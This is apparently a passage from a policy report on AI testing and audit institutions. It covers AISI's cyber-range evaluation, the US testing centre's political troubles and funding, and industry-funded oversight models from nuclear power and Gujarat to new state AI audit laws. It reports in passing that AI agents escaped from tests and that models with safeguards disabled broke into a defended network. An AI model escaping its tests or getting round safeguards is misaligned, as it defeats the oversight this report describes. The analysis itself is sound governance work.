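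Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several ways in which the test was easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automatic protection but no human defenders, and some Windows security features were off for technical reasons. A badly configured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The NCSC's Peter Haigh warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

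AISI nevertheless calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". Better tools, a larger budget or a human guide could have improved the models' performance. This is compatible with Haigh's warning because he was concerned with how well a real organisation might defend itself, while AISI was considering how much harder an attacker could try.

Like METR's tasks, Zero Energy became so easy that it no longer shows how far capabilities have advanced. If each new test takes five months to build and lasts for one generation of models, AISI will need to build several at once, which the extra £120 million could pay for.

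Burnham received the results before his speech on 30 November, but they became public about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI said AISI had tested an earlier version and that the released model had stricter safeguards against misuse. Ministers therefore learned from the test what the model could do if someone got past the safeguards, but there is no sign that the test changed the release date.

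Safeguards protect the public only while a company controls the model. AISI also measures how far models that anyone can download lag behind the best closed ones in cyber skills. It found a gap of four to seven months for recent models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. GPT-6 Astra came out in early September 2026. If the gap holds, a downloadable model could match it between January and April 2027, and users could remove any safeguards. The gap is probably the most useful number AISI gives ministers, because they can use it to estimate how long they have to prepare.

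### From safety to security

On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* says the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The institute gained a criminal misuse team, which works with the Home Office on subjects including fraud and AI-generated images of child abuse.

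Critics thought this narrowed the institute's focus. An AI system that unfairly rejects job applicants or benefit claims can harm many people without threatening national security. They also feared that a security agency would study how criminals and hostile states use AI and neglect how the systems themselves behave.

Kyle replied that the institute's work "won't change". He also wrote in a letter to Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. AISI's later record mostly supports him. It has continued to research loss of control, as the AI minister, Narayan, confirmed to Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the Alignment Project started after the name change. It has also published a large study of how AI persuades people, a subject that goes beyond narrow questions of security.

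The critics have a stronger case on bias, which the government explicitly excluded. Ministers can answer that existing regulators deal with discrimination, but those regulators generally examine an AI system only once it is in use. AISI is the body with access to models before release, so if it does not look for bias then, probably nobody in the British government will.

### Access by consent

AISI's access to new models proved fragile in September 2026, when Anthropic did not give it Mythos 5.1 and said that only a set of American organisations could use the model. The White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with AISI until the US government had reviewed them. An American official quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* said the aim was to secure American systems first. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells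 OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

De Zoete told a parliamentary committee that AISI could still test a range of models representing the industry's main advances through its "trusted relationships". He pointed out that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. This is a reasonable defence of the voluntary system, which has given AISI access to more companies' models, and at an earlier stage, than almost any other outsider. Companies may also share more with people who help them than with inspectors who can punish them.

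The interruption seems to have been short. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not name them all, so outsiders cannot tell whether AISI has since had access to Mythos 5.1. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* quotes his warning that anyone who relies on other people's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

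Cavanaugh and Camilleri see reliance on the companies' goodwill as a threat to AISI's whole way of working. This reliance may also affect what AISI publishes, though that is hard to prove. Public funding protects AISI from donors who dislike its findings, but a company that dislikes them can still withhold its next model from AISI.

### Whether a law would help

AISI has no statutory basis. It is part of a government department, so ministers can change its name, subjects or budget without new legislation, and they have already changed its name and subjects. They have also reorganised the departments around it. The House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a committee's letter to Narayan, places him in both the Cabinet Office and a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

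Parliament has had trouble getting timely responses from AISI. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete in September that it had asked for a meeting in July and waited almost two months for confirmation. AISI was busy that summer, but an act of Parliament could require it to report to committees at fixed times.

The government has resisted giving AISI legal powers. When an MP asked about them in July 2025, the minister replied that most AI systems should be regulated "at the point of use" by existing expert regulators (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). This makes sense for a medical device or a credit check, but less sense for a model that can break into a computer network during testing, before it has any users.

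Pressure for a law has grown since then. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill in September 2026. In the same month, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, to prohibit superintelligent AI. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* points out that without government support, the bill is unlikely to pass.

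A law could require developers to give AISI access to a model before selling it in Britain. Most companies would probably comply to keep their British customers, and AISI could then publish unwelcome results without risking its access to the next model. But such a law would not have given AISI access to Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was not offering that model in Britain. It also could not easily force an American company to defy a request from its own government.

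The law would be more effective against a change of policy in London. AISI's budget, unusual pay and access to the prime minister have survived two changes of prime minister, but each new government could have ended them. If AISI were established in law, a minister who wanted to close it or stop its tests would first have to persuade Parliament.

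## A state institute and a change of government: the US centre for testing AI

The US government has had a small centre for testing AI models since 2023 and has renamed it twice. The centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards. Like AISI in Britain, it tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers and has no statutory basis.

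The centre survived the change of president in January 2025, but in 2026 it lost two directors and officials told it to stop publishing its assessments of AI models. By November its staff were reporting informally to the White House.

### Three names

| Name | From | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| US AI Safety Institute | 2023 | Lead American work on AI safety and trust, including tests of advanced models |
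| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | June 2025 | Act as industry's main contact in government for testing, with a focus on national security and standards |
| Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | Autumn 2026 | Almost the same, with "super intelligence" in place of "AI" |

The 2025 change affected the mandate most. President Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, dropped the word "safety" from the name, and officials told MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, that this reflected a shift towards innovation and standards. The new tasks, summarised in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, covered national security risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. They also included work that had more to do with competition than safety, such as studying how widely people use foreign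 AI systems.

The centre's present duties include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. This gives the centre a conflict of interest as an evaluator. If its staff found an American model dangerous, publishing the result would help foreign governments argue for the rules the centre is supposed to resist.

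The centre's third name came from President Trump, who began calling AI "super intelligence" in September 2026, as Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports. The centre's tasks hardly changed. By 30 September, NIST's general web page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), also used the new term as its title.

Much of the work also continued under the new name. As the Safety Institute, the centre tested a model jointly with its British counterpart before release and drafted guidelines for developers. As CAISI, it worked with the British again, evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and agreed to help test AI systems that federal agencies buy. It also held three workshops on how to monitor AI systems after release, which led to a report by NIST (2026) in March. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*,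 MacKenzie described the 2025 change as a continuation of the institute's core mission, which was a fair description of the centre's first year as CAISI. MacKenzie also credited support from both parties and from industry.

### From April to November 2026

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the centre's director in April 2026. The White House forced him out four days later. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, and some officials took the same view. Chris Fall replaced him.

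In May the centre announced that it would test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI, then took the announcement down. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the White House ordered the removal while it finished an executive order on AI.

Trump signed the order on 2 June. It invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before a wider release. Mondaq's *AI* (2026) notes that the order expressly rules out compulsory licensing. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) explains that the order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency the job of developing classified benchmarks. Some officials complained that the order set up a new group to do work the centre was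 already doing.

The following week, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the centre to stop publishing assessments of models while the government put the order into effect. The centre continued testing privately.

The centre still published at least one assessment after that. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July, and NIST (2026) released it on 17 July. GLM-5.2 is a Chinese model that anyone can download. The centre found that it was probably the most capable model of that kind when it came out in June. Its overall abilities were similar to those of an American model released six months earlier, while its hacking skills matched those of one released four months earlier. The four-month gap is at the short end of AISI's estimate of four to seven months. Officials may have allowed this assessment to be published because the model was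 Chinese, but they have not said so. If so, the public can read the centre's findings on Chinese models but not on the American models that most Americans use.

The centre also had little say in the government's most drastic decisions that summer. In June the administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and it asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Officials reportedly briefed Fall on what Anthropic's model could do, and his staff seem to have tested it a few days before it went offline. But according to Transformer, the decision resulted from a struggle between the president's advisers, and the tests hardly affected it. The Commerce Department lifted the controls at the end of June.

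In August the White House finished its framework for testing models under the executive order but kept it secret, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported the next month. Members of Congress began asking why the centre's reports had stopped. Burns's successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also the centre's acting director.

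On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it and reports to the president and his chief of staff. A month later, the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* cited two former officials who said the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which the article did not name.

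The centre still publishes some material. By mid-November it had released advice on preparing for incidents during the training and testing of AI systems, which NIST listed in its news. The advice was useful after a summer in which AI agents had escaped from tests, but developers can ignore it, and it includes no public information about any particular model.

### Independence and influence

Critics of the reporting arrangement fear that political officials could change or suppress the centre's findings to please AI companies. The findings cover risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, where false reassurance could be dangerous. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter, which favours secrecy and gives less attention to consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

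Others think closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. British experience partly supports this. AISI has long had access to the prime minister, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's adviser on AI. The centre, by contrast, was further from the White House in June and had almost no effect on what happened to Anthropic's models.

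But AISI can also publish, and Burnham quickly released AISI's November letter to him. The American centre may have the president's attention but not be free to tell anyone else what it found. Because the arrangement is informal, outsiders don't know what the White House may ask for, or whether the centre's scientists can object.

Some secrecy may be justified, because a detailed account of a model's hacking skills could show criminals which attacks to try, and intelligence agencies cannot test a model against classified threats in public. The centre could keep its methods secret and still publish its conclusions. AISI did something close to this with Zero Energy.

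OpenAI has asked the government to give the centre more money and responsibility. OpenAI's chief of global affairs has said that the centre's staff are good at their jobs, and the company may believe this. It also has a commercial reason to prefer the centre to security officials, because the centre can only advise, while security officials might persuade the president to delay a release.

Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights non-profit, asks what government testing is for if companies already hire evaluators. One answer is that a company cannot dismiss a government office the way it can end an agreement with METR. The centre can also compare its test results with intelligence about what foreign hackers are doing, if the security agencies share it. These advantages don't help the public much if the government doesn't release the centre's conclusions.

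### Six times or eight times as much

Congress gave the centre $10 million in fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the two years before. Transformer put its funding for the year at about $15 million, because the centre also had a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government technology, spread over two years:

$10 million + ($10 million ÷ 2) = $15 million

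Whether people count the loan explains most of the disagreement about how far the centre lags behind AISI.

| Source | US budget | Britain's budget compared with it | British budget this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associated Press | $10 million | About 8 times | About $80 million |
| Transformer | About $15 million | Almost 6 times | Almost $90 million |

Both implied figures are close to AISI's annual budget of about £66 million, or $86 million at $1.30 to the pound. Neither comparison seems to include the extra £120 million that Britain announced in October.

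The larger ratio is the better guide to the centre's long-term position. The loan money runs out after two years and normally has to be repaid, so it can buy computing power or software but cannot safely fund permanent jobs. The smaller ratio better describes what the two bodies could spend in 2026.

Transformer also reports that AISI has more than three times the centre's staff. It points out that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by the centre. The centre may have reported flaws privately, but its public record is poor for a government body in the country where both companies are based.

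The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $81 billion in total regular spending for fiscal year 2027, which began in October. The committee supports AI research at NIST in general terms. In November the Associated Press still gave the centre's allocation as $10 million a year, or about 0.012% of that total. Even $100 million would be only 0.12%, which is too small for cost to explain why Congress has not given the centre more.

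### What a law would change

The AI Security and Innovation Act would establish the centre and its duties in law, so a president could not abolish it or change its duties alone. Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman who sponsors the bill, has argued that the Safety Institute and CAISI did many of the same things, and that it is unhealthy for each administration to "spin up a brand-new agency".

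The bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032. It would also give the centre a fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

Obernolte considers $20 million insufficient. At the committee's meeting he proposed $100 million a year, then withdrew the amendment and said that nobody could yet know the right amount. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that an earlier draft law of his, the Great American AI Act, also included $100 million a year. According to Transformer's sources, House rules prevented the committee from exceeding the Appropriations Committee's ceiling of $20 million.

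An authorisation sets the amount that Congress may spend on a programme, but the money comes from a separate appropriation each year. Congress could authorise $100 million and appropriate only $10 million. It has funded the centre for three years without formal authorisation, so the bill's figure matters mainly as a signal to the people who write the annual budget.

A law would have prevented only some of the centre's troubles:

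| Problem in 2026 | Effect of a law that established the centre |
|---|---|
| The White House removed a director after four days | None, unless Congress limited the grounds for dismissal |
| The director's post stayed empty | None, although Congress could set a deadline for filling it |
| Officials halted published assessments | None, unless Congress required the centre to publish |
| The president gave classified testing to other agencies | Little, because he could still assign similar work elsewhere |
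| The administration chose a new name | It would need Congress to change a name set in law |
| The budget stayed at $10 million | Congress could provide more but would not have to |

As with AISI, the greatest benefit would be protection against abolition. A president hostile to the centre would have to persuade Congress to close it or find a way to leave it idle, and members of Congress would have clearer grounds to challenge the latter.

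To protect the centre's findings as well, Congress would need to write specific duties into the law. It could, for example, require the centre to publish a summary of each assessment within 60 days and to tell a congressional committee whenever an official blocked publication. Even then, the centre would need companies' consent to test their unreleased models, because its agreements with them are voluntary.

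A law can also preserve a poor mandate. In January, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, supported putting the centre into law but said it should concentrate on standards. By July he was telling Congress that testing models was important work and needed more resources. If Congress had written his first view into law in January, the centre might have needed another act before it could expand its testing.

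Obernolte and his Democratic partner, Lori Trahan, split their draft into 11 bills so that different committees could consider them. By 17 September, none of those that had passed the Science Committee had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Obernolte hoped to combine them for a vote in December. Any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends in early January 2027 would have to start again in the next one.

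### Moving the centre

Some lawmakers think the centre is in the wrong part of government. The Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth, and a test result that delays a profitable American product may conflict with that purpose. The AI Security and Innovation Act would order a study of whether the centre should leave NIST and either join another Commerce office or become a separate agency within the department. The draft Great American AI Act would move it out of NIST and have it license private auditors.

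Members of the Science Committee have also discussed placing the centre in other departments, including Energy, War and State. Energy is the strongest candidate of the three because it already has supercomputers and experience with national security research. State has more expertise in diplomacy, and War in military uses of AI.

Each of these moves could make the centre less open. As part of a civilian agency that writes standards, it used to share its findings with the public and other researchers. Analysts told the Wall Street Journal that this sharing would probably stop if security agencies took more control. A move to the Department of War would make that even more likely. Making the centre a separate agency inside Commerce would keep it civilian and give its director more standing, but would not resolve the conflict with the department's commercial purpose.

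Moving would also disrupt the centre's work, because staff would spend months on new contracts, computer systems and security rules while companies kept releasing models. The centre is badly placed to manage this without a permanent director. A clear duty to publish would do more for its independence than moving.

### Recruiting after a dismissal

Testing experts can easily earn more at companies, so Kratsios wants the centre to attract talented people for "tours of duty", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. They would serve in government for a limited time and then return to their careers.

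Short tours in government are a sensible way to bring in people who know the latest models, since the government does not have to match a company's pay for a whole career. But someone who expects to go back to an AI company has a reason to avoid offending it. Training also takes up much of a short tour. If a new tester needs six months to learn the job, she works at full strength for three quarters of a two-year tour, but only half of a one-year tour.

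The centre therefore needs some specialists who stay. According to Transformer, many people thought in July that it had some of the best technical staff in Washington. Its staff included Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety and the founder of the Alignment Research Center. The Associated Press has since reported departures, but not how many people left or why.

Burns's dismissal makes recruitment harder, and more money cannot easily fix that. A researcher who leaves an AI company for government may give up her salary, her place on a project and her unvested shares, even if she serves for only four days. If the White House can remove her because it dislikes her former employer, she also has to guess which companies will be out of favour when she arrives.

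Few people outside the leading AI companies have worked on frontier models, so excluding one company's former staff rules out a good part of the qualified candidates. The administration could fairly ask whether a former Anthropic researcher should judge Anthropic's models, or those of its rivals. An ordinary conflict-of-interest rule would address most of that concern by requiring him to sell any shares and leave decisions about Anthropic to a colleague. With such a rule, the next candidate would also know in advance what the government expected.

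Extra money would help with pay, but it would not fund a large staff at market rates. Pay and overheads at OpenAI and Anthropic were roughly $600,000 a person in 2023. At that rate, $10 million would cover 16 people and $20 million would cover 33. The centre can employ more people if they are willing to accept lower government salaries. The bill also limits how many "critical technical experts" the centre may hire. Obernolte proposed removing the limit, but he withdrew that amendment too.

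## Oversight paid for by industry: nuclear operators, pollution auditors and AI auditors

Industries often pay for their own oversight. Companies hire accountants to check their books, and factories in some countries hire engineers to measure their pollution. This costs taxpayers little, but it makes overseers more likely to serve the interests of the companies they oversee.

How well industry-funded oversight works depends on how it is set up. American nuclear operators have paid for tough inspections of their own plants since the early 1980s. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat paid for audits that often falsely cleared them, until researchers tried another way of choosing and paying the auditors. In 2026 Illinois, California and the White House adopted plans for outside audits of AI companies, each of which lets a company choose its own auditor.

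### How nuclear operators inspect one another

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and the operators misread what was happening. The same kind of valve had stuck at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio 18 months earlier. The operators there had coped, but nobody passed the lesson on to Three Mile Island.

That December the utilities that ran America's nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The political scientist Joseph Rees studied it in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). His title refers to the utilities' belief that another serious accident at any plant could end the whole industry, because the public and the government would not distinguish good operators from bad ones.

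INPO sends a team to each plant for about two weeks, roughly every two years. The team includes INPO staff and engineers and managers borrowed from other utilities, who know from their own jobs how a good control room runs. The team watches people at work, checks equipment and paperwork, and then rates the plant from 1 (the best) to 5.

INPO does not publish the ratings. Rees says it shows them to all the utilities' chief executives together at a private annual meeting. An executive with a badly rated plant must then face the people whose businesses he is putting at risk. Poor ratings can also cost money. The utilities jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which has required its members to belong to INPO and has considered the ratings when setting premiums.

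INPO is backed up by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses plants and can shut them down. In Rees's account of Peach Bottom, another plant in Pennsylvania, pressure from other utilities was not enough until the NRC stepped in. INPO had criticised the plant for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC closed it after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that senior management was at fault and that the plant should not restart until this changed. The company's chairman and president soon left.

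INPO has some protection against capture by the industry, even though its members' dues pay for it and utility executives sit on its board. No single plant can pick its inspectors or stop their pay, and a utility that left would put its insurance at risk. INPO also leaves lobbying to a separate organisation. Its first president, Eugene Wilkinson, had commanded the US Navy's first nuclear-powered submarine, and many of his colleagues had also served in the Navy's nuclear programme. Utility staff on loan to INPO see how things are done at many other plants and then return to their employers, so INPO does not have to persuade them to give up their careers.

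### What INPO's record shows

American reactors became much more reliable after 1980. A typical reactor shut down automatically about seven times in 1980 and about once a year by the early 1990s. The plants produced less than 60% of their maximum output in 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s. No American nuclear plant has had as serious an accident since Three Mile Island.

It is hard to tell how much of this INPO caused. Every operator joined, so there are no similar plants outside INPO for comparison. The NRC also tightened its rules after the accident, operators gained experience, and utilities closed some of their worst plants. From the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, which rewarded owners who kept their reactors running. Even without INPO, utilities had a commercial reason to prevent shutdowns, because an idle reactor earns nothing.

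Rees's case studies are better evidence than the national figures because they trace particular changes to INPO's pressure. They make it likely that INPO helped, but cannot show how much. INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the pressure. The corrosion had gone on for years without INPO or the NRC catching it.

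Outsiders cannot easily check INPO's judgement, because it keeps its plant reports confidential. INPO argues that people speak more openly to inspectors who will not publish what they hear. The Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, sued the NRC to obtain safety reports that INPO had voluntarily given the agency, but a federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the NRC could withhold them.

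INPO is also a poor example of acting before harm. The utilities created it nine months after the Three Mile Island accident, which destroyed a reactor and frightened the country. They were lucky that the accident released little radiation and killed nobody directly. If another industry waits for an accident before it sets up inspections, that accident may do much more harm.

### The audit experiment in Gujarat

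Gujarat began requiring pollution audits of many factories in 1996, after a court order. Each factory hired and paid a private auditor, who measured its emissions and reported to the state regulator. The auditor therefore depended on the factory for next year's work.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested a different system in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They worked with the regulator for two years and studied 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose 233 of these plants at random for the new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system made four changes:

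- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, so the plants no longer controlled their pay.
- Independent engineers went back to a random sample of plants soon after the audits and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The old system turned out to be almost worthless. Its auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), when the true figure was 59%. Many of the reported readings fell just below the limit. Out of 100 plants, then, 93 would pass, but only 41 would be clean. Even if every clean plant passed, the chance that a plant with a pass was clean would be:

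41 ÷ 93 = 44%

Someone who knew nothing about a plant except that it was in Gujarat's audit system would already put the chance at 41%.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems reported much more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people.

The plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount compared with the usual variation between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which risked the most from an accurate report because the regulator saved its heaviest penalties for extreme violations. Honest audits might have changed little without a regulator ready to act on them.

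Because the researchers made several changes together, the experiment cannot show how much random assignment of auditors or repeat measurements would achieve without the other. But the comparison is far stronger than any available for INPO, because the researchers chose at random which plants got the new system. Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors in 2015.

The two cases suggest that industry funding does less damage when the company under inspection cannot choose the inspector. Utilities ultimately pay for INPO's inspectors, just as industry paid for Gujarat's auditors, but a plant manager cannot replace an INPO inspector with a more lenient one.

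### Illinois makes audits compulsory

Illinois became the first American state to require independent safety audits of frontier AI developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the requirement into law on 6 July 2026 as part of SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The bill had support from both parties, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52–5 in the state senate and 110–0 in the house, which passed the senate's text without amendments.

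From 1 January 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires annual audits of companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. A company that passes these limits later has 90 days before the requirement applies. Each company must hire an outside auditor with "demonstrated competence", which includes experience of employing or contracting people who understand the safety of frontier models. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the company may not make payment depend on the result.

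A ban on payment by results does not remove the incentive to be lenient. Suppose, with invented figures, that an auditor earns $2 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the work for another five years. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing the client by 30 percentage points, its average cost to the auditor is:

0.30 × 5 × $2 million = $3 million

The developer has broken no rule by paying in full for the harsh report and then hiring another auditor. This gives auditors a reason to be lenient, which Duflo and her colleagues removed in Gujarat. A non-profit such as METR, which refuses fees from AI companies, could do the audit unpaid, but the developer would still have to choose it.

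The audit covers compliance more than safety. A developer must write a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and the auditor checks whether the company has followed it and met the Act's other requirements for frameworks and disclosure. A company that follows a weak framework could therefore get a good report. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough authority, so an audit could still reveal that a safety team has little real power.

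Auditors get good access by the standards of the field. The company must give them all the material they reasonably need, without redactions, but it can make them read it on its premises and restrict their notes. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's attorney general and emergency management agency. It must describe the nature of each redaction as far as it safely can.

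The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Violations include a company's failure to follow its own framework. For the smallest company the audits cover, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. A large developer may worry more about publicity than about the fine.

Annual audits may also be too infrequent, because AI agents' time horizons could grow eightfold between audits. The Act partly makes up for this by requiring companies to send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. But companies write these summaries themselves, and the auditor might not check them until the following year.

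### California approves auditors but does not require audits

California's two audit laws, both signed on 9 September 2026, focus more on who the auditors are. SB 813 concerns independent verification organisations (IVOs), private auditors whose expertise in assessing AI risks a state agency has recognised. In *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, the office of state senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, called it "a first-in-the-nation framework" for independent assessments. Unlike the Illinois law, SB 813 does not require anyone to get an assessment.

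The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for IVOs. Applicants will have to describe their staff's qualifications and the tests they plan to use. They must not depend on the company they assess for their operations or management, but it may pay them at market rates if the payment does not depend on the result. The agency must also create a procedure for suspending IVOs or ending their status for reasons such as conflicts of interest, misleading audit reports and cybersecurity lapses.

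Working groups, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, will help develop the standards. This resembles INPO's use of people from other utilities, except that the engineers will advise on rules rather than inspect one another. Their involvement should make the standards more practical, but it could also make them easier to meet. A lot therefore depends on whether the agency can tell engineers' technical objections from their commercial ones.

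Companies have only weak reasons to hire an IVO. An early version of SB 813 would have given certified developers a defence against some injury claims. Under the final law, if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The change is probably better while auditing is immature, because a lenient auditor could have sold legal protection under the early version. But it leaves California with nothing like the insurance that ties nuclear operators to INPO.

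AB 1405, the other law, sets up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may sell or carry out the audits it covers, according to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The public can report misconduct to the agency, which can investigate auditors, remove them from the register and refer them to the attorney general. Auditors may not punish employees for whistleblowing.

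The rules on moving between auditor and company weakened as the bill went through the legislature. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version bars them only from seeking or accepting such a job while taking part in the audit, so an auditor could finish a favourable report and apply to the company a few days later. The agency might still object if it could show that the hope of a job had affected the auditor's independence, but that would be much harder to prove than the date on which the auditor took the job.

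Business groups opposed AB 1405 on different grounds. Citizen Portal, which summarises public hearings, reports that Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called an earlier draft premature because AI auditing had no objective standards. She warned that a register without such standards would encourage poor audits and "breed distrust". Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition, a campaign group, replied in effect that companies already rely on audited accounts, and called the bill a good first step.

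Bennett had a point about the order of events, because registration identifies an auditor and lets the state punish misconduct, but does not by itself show that the auditor can find a dangerous capability. California's SB 813 partly addresses this by having the agency examine the methods of auditors who apply to become IVOs. Illinois companies would benefit from being able to choose from the approved IVOs, but their own duty begins on the day California's criteria are due, and the agency is unlikely to have approved many by then.

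### The federal draft and the White House Accord

The draft Great American AI Act would have the US centre for testing AI license private auditors, and would require frontier companies to have a licensed auditor. Transformer points out that the companies would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. The draft would also override some state laws. Most Democrats thought the override too broad, which left the draft almost no chance of passing in the present Congress. By October Congress was considering another bill, the FRONTIER Act, which includes independent evaluation.

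Licensing would be an improvement only if the centre had something to base licences on. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a related criticism of a blueprint for a federal framework. It argues that the duties the blueprint presents as a list are really a sequence, in which outside audits and other central requirements rely on earlier steps that nobody has spelled out.

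In the meantime the federal government relies on a promise, the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the four layers each company will have: internal controls on its models, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports.

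The Accord is voluntary. Its signatories accept only that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law as the technology develops, according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord does not appoint a common auditor or set a single testing method. The companies will meet regularly to agree on standards.

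On 3 December the White House and the companies added dates, reported by Reuters in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*:

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
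| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance |

The deadlines make the Accord easier to judge, because within weeks it will be clear whether each company has hired an auditor. But the auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, so at first they may have to assess the companies' controls without agreement on what good controls are, or help write the standards they will later apply.

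Following the Accord is also unlikely to satisfy Illinois's requirements. Companies can meet them by complying with an equivalent federal law, regulation or guidance document, but only one that requires independent audits, and the Accord is voluntary, so it does not require them.

### Taking the choice away from the company

The table compares these arrangements by who controls the auditor.

| System | Compulsory? | Who chooses the auditor or inspector | Who pays | Who checks the work |
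|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | In practice, through insurance | INPO | All operators | The NRC also inspects the plants |
| Gujarat, old system | Yes | The plant | The plant | Almost nobody |
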